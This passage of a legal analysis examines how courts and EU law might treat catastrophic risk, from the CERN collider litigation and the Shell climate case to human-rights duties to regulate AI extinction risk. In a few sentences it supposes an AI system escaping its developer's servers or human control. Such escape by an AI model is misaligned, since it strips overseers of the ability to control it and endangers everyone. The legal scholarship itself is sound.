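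The judges distinguished the complaint about CERN's collider from their earlier reactor cases. Everyone agreed that a reactor holds deadly radioactivity and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it, whereas in the collider case it was disputed whether the danger existed.

The decision is weakest where it distinguishes a possibility that scientists discuss from a mere hypothesis. Physicists had discussed the creation of black holes in the collider, and a few thought that a disaster was possible. The court answered that even these few claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions that most scientists rejected. It added that weighing the two sides was the government's job, and that judges may check whether the government has done so responsibly but cannot settle a scientific controversy. This is reasonable where nearly all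 experts agree, but it gives little guidance where they are seriously divided.

The favourable standards also have limited authority. Three judges, rather than a full senate of the court, made the order, and they did not need those standards to dismiss the complaint. They left open whether Germany has any duty of protection when the danger comes from an international organisation to which it belongs.

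A court in North Rhine-Westphalia later reached the same scientific conclusion. It relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports to find that the collider posed no hazard, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

### Sancho and the problem of interested experts

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit to stop the collider for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching the argument about black holes. The plaintiffs had relied on a law that requires an environmental review of major federal actions, and the judge held that the American contribution to a European machine was not one.

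The American law professor Eric Johnson regretted that no court had ruled on the substance and set out to show how one might. American judges deciding on an urgent injunction normally compare the harm each side would suffer if it lost. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argued that this method fails when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. He expected courts to need a better method and listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the technologies that might lead to the next such case.

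He proposed that judges examine how far they can trust a safety assessment rather than try to settle the physics. They would consider whether the underlying theory might be defective and whether the scientists might have been mistaken, credulous, neglectful or biased.

Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists announced in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to create a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction at CERN, might create one. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed in an experiment. After a respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned new work. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the resulting paper in 2008, which drew on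 the behaviour of stars.

Most of the people who could judge the danger of the Large Hadron Collider also had an interest in the experiment. CERN boasted that half of the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and all five members of its 2008 safety group worked in its theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the outcome of the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". CERN's chief scientific officer told a journalist that officials had instructions to call the probability of a disaster zero rather than very small.

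Johnson therefore wants judges to consider the organisation's culture, the careers at stake and the complexity of the safety argument. A longer argument requires scientists to choose more assumptions, which leaves more room for bias. He also wants judges to compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. His best example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who considered the collider's risk negligible in the same book in which she warned that, before the financial crisis, experts had overlooked unlikely events and had conflicts of interest.

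A more charitable reading of the changing arguments is that CERN responded to criticism by looking for better evidence. The 2008 paper gave reasons to think the collider safe that would hold even if Hawking radiation did not exist. Johnson himself says the history does not prove the collider dangerous. A judge can use his method to decide how much to trust an assessment, but not to estimate how likely the disaster is. The method supports ordering an independent review more strongly than it supports ordering a permanent halt.

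### When the safety argument may be wrong

A more basic objection to safety assessments does not depend on anyone being biased. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that any calculation of a risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, readers must still allow for the possibility that the report is mistaken. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

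P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part covers the case in which the report is right, and the second the case in which it is wrong. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second part is then one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), while the first is about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

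Scientific arguments plausibly fail at least one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, producing fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman.

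An older American collider, which began operating in about 2000, provides a closer example. Its safety case included a calculation of about 30 steps that put the risk of converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The safety case had counted the Earth's survival as evidence, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When the researchers corrected for this, the estimated risk fell below one in a trillion per year.

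Ord and colleagues then applied their point to CERN. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

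They suggest adding independent arguments, because several arguments are less likely to all fail than a single one. They praise the 2008 CERN paper for doing this. If black holes did not evaporate as expected, a second argument applied, and if that failed too, the evidence from stars remained.

Ord and colleagues address the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe either. They argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so the world is just as likely to end because somebody did not drop one. They also apply their method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example rises to about one in ten million.

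The calculation depends heavily on its least certain number, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, and correcting the mistake in the older collider's case made the risk look smaller. The black hole scenario would also have required several unlikely things to be true together, so the chance of disaster if the argument failed may have been far below one in a thousand.

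The German court's demand for a coherent account is relevant here because such an account gives a reason to think this number is not negligible. The judges and Ord and colleagues also agree that science is fallible. In its order on CERN, the Bundesverfassungsgericht followed *Kalkar* in describing scientific knowledge as the latest state of "unrefuted possible error". But the judges inferred that people must live with the remaining uncertainty, while the three researchers think someone should estimate it before the machine is switched on. The court's view is easier to defend for a machine that cannot do harm by any established mechanism. If there is a plausible mechanism, it is hard to see why the possibility of error should be ignored.

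### What judges would ask about AI

A court that followed the CERN decision would first require the claimant to describe the steps from present AI systems to extinction or loss of control. The claimant would also have to answer the main counterarguments and rely on work that other researchers can check. Judges might reach different conclusions about the two outcomes, since some steps towards loss of control are easier to observe than steps towards extinction.

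Courts would have to decide whether a case about AI is more like *Kalkar* or CERN. If experts agree that advanced AI is dangerous and disagree only about whether developers can control it, the state has to ensure the best possible protection. If they disagree about whether the danger exists, the claimant first has to establish that it does, and much would depend on how divided the experts are.

Courts would also want to know how likely the disaster is. The estimated probability of a collider disaster was so small that the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it was larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection known as "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, almost everything becomes forbidden. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". If so, correcting for flawed arguments matters less. Ord and colleagues note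 that the correction might turn an estimate of 10% into 10.001%. But estimates for AI rest largely on judgment, without a long record of accidents to support them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers warned of a disaster without large statistical trials to draw on.

German judges would also examine what the state has done. Under *Kalkar*, they would ask whether parliament itself has decided to permit the technology and whether the required precautions increase with scientific knowledge. Under the CERN order, they would ask whether the government has done its own risk analysis or merely accepted what developers say about their products. If the government funds or uses the systems, it might have to stop doing so, not just take precautions.

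Under its reactor cases, the European Court of Human Rights would ask whether the danger to the applicant is specific and imminent, which would be particularly hard to show for AI. The Swiss residents at least lived next to a plant and could challenge its licence. Developers can generally train an AI system without a licence, and the danger from a system that threatens everyone is not specific to any applicant. The court would probably tell an applicant who objects to advanced AI as such what it told the neighbours of Beznau, that this is a matter for democratic politics.

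## Milieudefensie v Shell and the duties of companies

Companies build most advanced AI, but every human rights ruling discussed so far concerns what states must do. Legal scholars who want to prevent extinction by AI have therefore looked mainly to governments. For example, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have an international obligation to regulate the technology.

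Companies, unlike states and international organisations, generally have no immunity from civil courts. Environmental groups have used those courts to hold companies to standards that judges derive partly from human rights. The best-known attempt is the Dutch case against the oil company Shell.

### The 2021 order

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, started the case in 2018 with six other organisations. They wanted Shell to cut its CO2 emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 emissions come from their own installations and scope 2 emissions from producing the energy they buy. Scope 3 emissions are those of suppliers and customers, and for an oil company they come mainly from people burning its fuel. In 2023 Shell reported 57 million tonnes for scopes 1 and 2 together, and 1,147 million tonnes for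 scope 3.

In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the combined emissions of the company, its suppliers and its customers by a net 45%. Shell had to achieve this result for its own emissions, but owed only a "significant best-efforts obligation" for those of its suppliers and customers. The judges thought Shell could influence what its customers burn, because it decides which products to sell and whether to invest in new oil and gas fields. They took the 45% figure from climate science, which held that a worldwide cut of that size by 2030 gives the best chance of avoiding the worst effects of climate change.

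The district court did not let the organisations sue on behalf of the present and future population of the whole world, because those interests were too varied to combine in one claim. It did accept a claim for current and future generations of Dutch residents, and the appeal court upheld this. Dutch law is therefore more generous on this point than the courts in Karlsruhe and Strasbourg have been. However, the appeal judges did not discuss the unborn separately. They reasoned that people in the Netherlands have similar interests because climate change will affect everyone in such a small area in much the same way. The objection to a worldwide claim would be weaker in the case of extinction, which would affect everyone on Earth in the same way.

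### How human rights reached a private company

Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, conduct that no statute forbids can still be unlawful if it violates an unwritten legal standard of proper social conduct. For example, a haulage firm might send its lorries past a primary school just as lessons end. No traffic rule forbids this, but a judge may decide that a careful firm would choose another time or road. Because the standard is open, the judge needs other sources to interpret it, and the children's right to life is an obvious one. Dutch lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of human rights. The rights still bind only the state directly, but they help to determine what private parties owe each other.

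In *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal began by finding that protection against dangerous climate change is a human right. It cited *KlimaSeniorinnen*, UN resolutions, and rulings from Pakistan, Colombia, Brazil, India and the US state of Montana. It also relied on *Urgenda* (2019), in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by 25% by the end of 2020.

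The judges then turned to documents that are not legally binding to determine what society expects of companies. The most important were the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council had endorsed unanimously. The Guiding Principles distinguish the state's duty to protect people from the company's responsibility to respect their rights. A company should avoid infringing the rights of others and "address adverse human rights impacts with which they are involved". It can be involved by causing the harm, by contributing to it, or through a business partner that causes it in connection with the company's products. The company has this responsibility even if the local government does not enforce those rights.

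Under the Guiding Principles, a large company should do more than a small one, and any company should do more where the harm is severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. Shell had endorsed the Guiding Principles and similar guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. This meant the court could measure Shell against standards the company had publicly accepted.

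The court considered how serious the danger was, how much Shell had contributed to it and how much Shell could do about it. It concluded that companies like Shell have their own obligation to limit CO2 emissions, even where no statute requires it. Shell argued that the EU's climate laws already settled what companies must do, but the judges replied that neither the European nor the Dutch legislature had declared those laws exhaustive.

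A claimant could use much of this reasoning against an AI developer. The first step would be the hardest, because the court relied on years of judgments and resolutions that treat climate protection as a human right, and no comparable rulings exist for extinction by AI. The claimant would have to start from the right to life itself and prove the danger of AI, whereas Shell had not seriously disputed the danger of climate change.

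An AI case might be easier in another respect. Dutch courts have a long-standing test for people who create dangerous situations, called *Kelderluik* after a 1965 ruling about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café. It considers how likely an accident is, how serious it would be and how much trouble it would take to prevent. The appeal court did not apply the test to Shell because worldwide climate change is not quite the kind of hazard the test was made for. An AI developer that releases an unsafe system looks more like the man who left the hatch open, so judges could ask what precautions it should have taken without first deciding how human rights apply to companies.

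### Why the court dropped the percentage

Shell won the appeal, although the court found that it had a general duty to reduce its emissions. The organisations had asked for a cut of 45%, or failing that 35% or 25%, so they had to show that the law required one of these percentages from Shell in particular.

The judges saw no threat of a breach for scope 1 and 2 emissions. Shell had promised to halve these emissions by 2030 from 2016 levels, which was slightly more than the organisations demanded. It had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023.

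The 45% figure was difficult to apply to Shell's scope 3 emissions because it is an average for the whole world and every sector. If Shell, which sells no coal, supplies gas to a factory that used to burn another company's coal, Shell's emissions rise but the world's may fall. Shell's customers also work in sectors that can change at different speeds. The International Energy Agency (IEA), for instance, expected emissions between 2022 and 2030 to fall by about 40% in buildings but only 20% in industry.

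The court then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. Each side had hired experts, who criticised each other's methods. Even in the organisations' own table, the required reductions ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The IEA's figures had changed within two years, from 35% to 28% for oil and from 18% to 23% for gas. The judges declined to base a binding standard for one company on a changing forecast.

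The appeal judges could perhaps have chosen the bottom of the range. In *Urgenda*, scientists and governments had agreed that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 25 to 40%, and the Supreme Court held the state to the lowest figure. In the organisations' table, every estimate was above the 25% that the organisations had asked for as a last resort. But Shell disputed the table, and the IEA's latest figure for gas was below 25%. Choosing the lowest figure also wouldn't have solved the problem of gas replacing coal. The stronger objection to the judgment is that it leaves Shell with an obligation nobody can measure. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Milieudefensie considers an obligation without a target not binding enough.

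The organisations had also invoked the precautionary principle. The court answered that the principle deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, whereas the consequences of emitting CO2 are known. The uncertainty was about the standard Shell had to meet, and precaution did not justify resolving it against a private party. This distinction would partly help a claimant in an AI case. Experts disagree about the consequences of building more powerful systems, so a court could use precaution to decide whether a developer has to take the danger seriously, but not to invent a numerical limit, such as the highest probability of extinction that a developer may accept.

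### Whether restraint by one company helps

The court gave a second reason for rejecting the claim about scope 3. Roughly two-thirds of Shell's emissions from fuel sales come from oil and gas that it resells from other producers. Shell could have complied with the 2021 order by giving up part of this trade, but another trader would have sold the same fuel to the same customers. Shell's expert pointed to the collapse of the energy trader Enron in 2001, which affected the spot oil market for only a few months. The organisations replied that Shell, with its own tankers and refineries, was much harder to replace, but they did not persuade the judges that limiting its sales would reduce emissions.

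AI companies make a similar argument when they say that a rival will build whatever they refuse to build. The court's reasoning supports them only in part. It accepted that limiting production may reduce emissions but objected to limiting sales, because the fuel would already exist. A developer that resells access to another company's model is like an oil trader. A developer that decides not to train a dangerous system prevents that system from existing, even if a rival later trains its own. If a single system could cause a catastrophe, removing one source of danger also does more good than removing one oil trader from the market. How much more depends on how quickly others would build similar systems, and a claimant would need evidence of this.

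### The Supreme Court and a different kind of claim

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. The court reviews whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately. It hears no new evidence. Shell maintains that the appeal judgment was right, including for Dutch energy security.

The judges will receive an independent opinion from the Attorney-General's office before they decide. In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, Milieudefensie expects the opinion by the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) allows for slightly later dates, with the ruling possibly as late as the third quarter of 2027. Until then, the appeal court's view that companies have their own climate duty is an important but unsettled precedent.

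In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling for oil and gas in new fields. The appeal court had practically suggested this approach. It said that Shell's planned investments might conflict with the company's standard of care, but that the court did not have to decide this because the claim was about percentages. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes a wider trend in which claimants ask judges to order specific preventive conduct instead of an abstract result.

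This approach would suit a claim about AI much better than the first one, because a judge can establish whether a developer had outsiders test a system before release, or whether its staff can shut the system down, while nobody can measure whether it has reduced the risk of extinction by 45%. The claimant would still have to show that a careful developer takes these precautions. Industry standards or the developer's published promises could serve as evidence, much as the Guiding Principles did against Shell.

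On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions produced when its customers burn its oil and gas, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026). By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not simply disclaim responsibility when customers misuse its models.

### An attempt to apply *Neubauer* to carmakers

The Dutch judges relied on human rights in general, but in Germany three directors of the environmental organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe tried to use the specific doctrine of *Neubauer* against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They wanted both companies to stop selling combustion-engine cars worldwide after October 2030, and Mercedes to stop earlier if the cars it had sold since the start of 2022 used up a budget of 516 million tonnes of CO2. The directors argued that every such car consumes part of Germany's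 remaining carbon budget and makes drastic restrictions on their freedom more likely later, so its sale already affects their rights.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2026), rejected the claims on 23 March. In the Mercedes judgment, it thought the predicted restrictions would probably concern the claimants' general right of personality, which protects privacy and self-determination. But it held that an advance interference-like effect requires a binding emissions budget, which companies do not have. The Constitutional Court had already held the same for the individual German states. If Mercedes sells another thousand cars, no rule makes a particular restriction inevitable. The court added that parliament would be responsible for future climate laws and that the claimants could not attribute them to a carmaker.

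*KlimaSeniorinnen* did not help the claimants either, because the three directors had not shown that their own situation met the European Court of Human Rights' strict test for individuals.

The legal scholars Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff criticise the first part of this reasoning in *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They argue that the Constitutional Court had used a rough budget for Germany that was not in any statute, and that a civil court could at least have tried to do the same for BMW. They concede that the attempt might have failed, as the Dutch judges' attempt did with Shell. They also stress that the claim was unusual because the directors complained only about future laws, not about damage from the emissions themselves.

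The ruling prevents claimants from using *Neubauer* against an AI company in the most direct way. No law sets a total amount of AI risk for a country or gives each developer a share of it. A claimant who claims that a developer's system endangers her life makes a different argument, which the Bundesgerichtshof did not consider. She would also need a court with jurisdiction over the developer. The German courts had jurisdiction over Mercedes because the company has its seat in Germany.

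### What the EU directive counts as an adverse impact

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require large companies to look for harm to human rights without waiting for a lawsuit. It turns the central idea of the Guiding Principles into law. Companies will have to identify adverse impacts in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains, and then prevent, reduce or end them. Article 1 covers "actual and potential" impacts (EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2025)), so the duty can apply before anyone has been harmed.

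The directive defines an adverse human rights impact as an impact on persons that results from the abuse of a human right. WTO Center's *Supply chain due diligence legislation of the European Union* summarises two ways to meet this definition. The simpler one is to show the abuse of one of the 16 rights listed in the directive's annex, which include the rights to life, liberty and privacy, and many rights of workers.

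The other way covers rights that are missing from the list but appear in one of 12 international instruments named in the annex, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This requires three further conditions:

- a company or other legal entity must be capable of abusing the right;
- the abuse must directly impair a legal interest that the instrument protects;
- the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk, given its business, its sector and the circumstances of the case.

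The word "abuse" is controversial. The Guiding Principles refer simply to impacts. *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (Bueno et al., 2024) warns that "abuse" suggests a state breaching its legal duties and could inadvertently raise the threshold. A company might then argue that an accident is not an abuse, however many people it kills. The directive's annex suggests otherwise, at least for the right to life. Its example, a death that security guards cause because the company failed to instruct or control them, does not require the company to have intended anyone to die.

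### Which developers the directive reaches

The EU weakened the directive before it applied, through an amending law known as Omnibus I that entered into force on 18 March 2026. Companies no longer have to adopt a climate transition plan, a duty the appeal court in The Hague had cited against Shell, and national fines cannot exceed 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029 (Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*).

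The directive now applies to EU companies with 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover of €1.5 billion, as Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* explains. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU is €1.5 billion, and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* lists no minimum number of employees for them. A separate test applies to groups with franchising or licensing arrangements.

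Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta easily earn enough in Europe to be covered. OpenAI and Anthropic probably do too, given how quickly they have grown, but this depends on how much of their revenue comes from European customers. Mistral, the best-known developer in the EU, almost certainly has too few employees. An American competitor with as few employees and enough European sales would be covered, because only EU companies have to meet the staff threshold.

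Turnover is also a poor measure of danger. A Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models for free may earn almost nothing from them in Europe, and a laboratory could train an extremely powerful system without selling anything. The directive covers neither unless it belongs to a group that meets the threshold for other reasons. It was written for companies with large factories and long supply chains, whose size is a reasonable sign of how many people they can harm.

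### Testing an entry for "risk of extinction"

If a human rights organisation asks a covered developer in 2029 to include "risk of extinction" in its due diligence, the developer's lawyers will have to decide whether that risk is a potential adverse human rights impact.

The claim would begin with the right to life. Because that right is on the list, the organisation would not have to satisfy the three extra conditions, which include foreseeability. The developer could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable anyway, since Druzin and colleagues name Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the people who have expressed concern about existential risk from AI.

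The two climate judgments would be most useful for interpreting the word "potential". In *Neubauer*, the court refused to wait for harm that nobody could correct once it had begun. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court required measures against future effects that may be irreversible. If potential impacts included only those that have started to appear, a company would not have to consider extinction until it was too late. Neither judgment binds anyone who applies the directive, and the European Convention is not among the 12 instruments in the annex, but a regulator or an EU court could still adopt the reasoning if it found it persuasive.

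The exclusion of future people is a clearer limit. The directive refers to an impact on "persons", and neither judgment gives the unborn enforceable rights that could extend the term to them. The developer therefore has to consider the deaths of everyone alive, but not the loss of all later generations. This hardly affects whether extinction belongs in the assessment, since billions of deaths are enough to include it. It would matter if the danger were so distant that everyone now alive would be dead before it arrived.

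The low or disputed probability is a more serious obstacle. The definition sets no minimum probability, and *Neubauer* suggests that sufficiently reliable indications of serious or irreversible damage should be enough to put a danger on the list. But under the directive, companies are to look first at the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and to rank what they find by severity and likelihood. The judgments cannot remove likelihood from the directive's text. Extinction is the most severe harm possible, but a developer may honestly believe that privacy violations or exploited data workers are far more likely. Because "risk of extinction" on its own is too vague to rank, the organisation's best reply would be to describe a specific way in which the developer's own systems could cause mass death, supported by the company's own test results.

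Due diligence should cover a harm even if it would fall on everyone. In *Neubauer*, the court rejected the idea that a danger to everyone affects no one individually. Due diligence also does not require a complainant, so the strict Strasbourg test for individual victims, which the Bundesgerichtshof used against the three directors, does not apply. But in practice, the procedure assumes that a company can identify and consult the people it affects, as a mining company can consult a neighbouring village. An AI developer cannot consult the world's population, and the directive does not indicate who should speak for it.

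Whether the directive applies may depend on where the danger comes from. If a system escapes from the developer's own servers during testing, the harm comes from the company's own operations, which the directive covers. If a customer uses the system to design a pathogen, coverage is much less certain, because downstream the directive covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. In this respect it is narrower than the duty in the Shell case, which extended to emissions from the petrol burned in customers' cars.

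If the entry stays in, the developer must take appropriate measures, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is, but does not have to guarantee that they work. A national authority could fine a developer that ignored the danger or had no plan for it. But the directive gives no figure for how much risk is too much, and an authority that tried to set one would face the same problem as the judges in The Hague. EU rules on general-purpose AI models address some of these dangers more directly.

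## The argument that states must already prevent extinction by AI

A developer covered by the EU directive may honestly rank extinction near the bottom of its list of risks. But Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the danger of human extinction.

They take climate litigation as their model and hope that claimants will bring AI before international human rights bodies in the same way. But they do not use the German court's idea that present laws can restrict people's later freedom. They rely on the precautionary principle and the right to life, and their argument has four steps:

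- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, not just a rule about the environment.
- The right to life obliges states to protect people against grave threats, even uncertain ones.
- AI may threaten the life of every human being.
- States must therefore regulate AI to reduce that threat.

They leave open what the regulation should look like.

### Precaution outside environmental law

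The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under that version, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Suppose a company wants to store a new solvent on a hill above a town's spring, and chemists disagree about whether it will seep into the water. Under the principle, the council must not wait for the chemists to agree before it requires a cheap lining under the tanks.

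Druzin and colleagues think precaution applies to extinction by AI even though scientists disagree about whether there is a threat at all. They consider this more difficult than cases where scientists agree that a risk exists, or accept that it may exist but cannot tell how likely it is.

The Rio Declaration is about the environment, so the argument depends on the precautionary principle extending further. Proponents point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that lets states adopt provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient. An EU court has also held that precaution covers public health and consumer safety. They add that the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns". If the principle was always meant to protect people, it should apply whether the danger comes from pollution or from AI.

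This is the least secure step as a statement of current law. A treaty on chemicals binds its parties only on chemicals, and EU law does not bind the United States or China. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 WTO panel, which noted that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. They also cite the scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. The International Court of Justice used precaution in 2025 to help determine what diligence requires, but it was dealing with the climate.

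Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle obliges states to act or merely allows them to. On the weaker reading, it protects governments that choose to regulate. WTO judges have held, for instance, that a state may base a health measure on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A country that restricted AI products could use this reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, but nobody could use it to challenge a country that did nothing.

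*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) gives the stronger reading some support. The European Court of Human Rights referred to precaution when it held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. Because this was a human rights case, it suggests that Druzin and colleagues may not need a general principle of precaution. If the right to life itself covers uncertain threats, the second step of their argument does not depend on the first.

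### How certain a threat to life must be

The right to life forbids the state to kill people arbitrarily and requires it to protect them from other dangers. The prohibition applies only to what state agents do, so it would cover a military AI system but not a commercial one. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the duty of protection, which also covers dangers created by private developers. The threat does not have to come from a person. The Strasbourg court has held that natural disasters can trigger the duty, so an AI system that nobody controlled presumably could too.

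The main obstacle is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher who had become obsessed with a boy shot the boy's father dead, and the family complained that the police had not protected them. The court held that a state breaches its duty in such a case only if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. A claim about extinction by AI would almost certainly fail this test, since nobody can say when the danger will arrive.

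Druzin and colleagues regard *Osman* as a rule for police work and turn to the court's rulings on dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living nearby, and in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the authorities failed to prepare for a deadly mudslide. These rulings require states to have laws that deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the laws must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. This duty fits AI much better than *Osman* does, because the state owes it to everyone the activity might endanger, without having to know who the victims will be.

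But the rulings support the argument less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They describe the rulings as dealing with threats that had yet to materialise, but in both cases people had died by the time the court ruled. The state's duty had begun before the deaths, but the judges identified it with hindsight, when the danger was no longer in doubt.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, went further in its 2019 interpretation of the right to life, General Comment 36. Under the comment, states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and they can violate the right even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that a state that ignored the causes of a violation would be "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". The Committee expressly endorsed a precautionary approach to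 environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

This is the best authority for the second step, because a danger can be reasonably foreseeable without being imminent. But a general comment guides interpretation and does not bind states, and the passage on precaution does not mention technology. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not allow individuals to complain to the Committee. China has signed but not ratified it.

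Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait. They note that the Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years in the future. It did, but the majority found no violation of the right to life because it thought 10 to 15 years gave Australia time to protect or relocate the islanders. The Committee did find violations of other rights, including the right to enjoy their culture.

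The same answer, that there is still time if the danger is ten years away, would be weaker if a government gave it about AI. Australia can build a sea wall in year eight or move the islanders in year nine. If an AI system can escape human control, the time for protective measures ends when it escapes, which may be well before anyone dies. There is also nowhere to relocate humanity.

### Toxic waste in Campania

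A Strasbourg judgment of January 2025 deals with uncertainty more directly than the cases above. It concerns the *Terra dei Fuochi* ("Land of Fires"), an area around Naples and Caserta with 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million inhabitants. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in the countryside there. The authorities had known of the buried hazardous waste since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates. The government did not start systematically identifying the contaminated areas until 2013.

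In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights applied the threshold of a "real and imminent" risk that it had discussed in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and held that Italy had violated the right to life. A risk is real if the threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable. It is imminent if the threat is close to the applicant in place and time.

The judges accepted that the risk was real, based on evidence of the dumping and the cancer studies. They also accepted that it was imminent, because the applicants had long lived in municipalities that the state itself had listed as affected, and the pollution around them had continued for decades. The applicants did not have to prove that a particular substance had caused a particular illness. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, points out that earlier claims of this kind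 had repeatedly failed for lack of such proof, and that this was the first pollution case in which the court found a violation of the right to life.

Italy had argued that there was no scientifically established link between the waste and any individual applicant's disease. The European Court of Human Rights replied, "in line with a precautionary approach", that this uncertainty could not remove the state's duty to protect, because investigating the risk is one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate and then cite the lack of evidence to argue that it had no duty.

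A claimant could similarly argue that a government that has never tested the AI systems companies train on its territory should not be able to rely on its own ignorance of what they can do. But in the Italian case, nobody disputed that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life, and the uncertainty was about whom they had harmed. Experts still disagree about whether AI poses a threat of extinction at all.

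Imminence would also remain a problem. The court could interpret it broadly because the applicants were already breathing the smoke. A claimant might persuade judges that an AI system connected to the internet is physically close to everyone, but would need forecasts to show that the danger is also close in time.

The judgment counts against organisations that want to sue on behalf of others. Five local associations had joined the case, and the court declared their complaints inadmissible because the special rules on standing from *KlimaSeniorinnen* apply only to climate change. Heri doubts that the distinction makes sense, because CO2 and toxic waste both come from many scattered sources and harm people over a wide area. Two of the judges made similar points in separate opinions. If the court will not extend the rules to another environmental problem, it is unlikely to extend them to AI.

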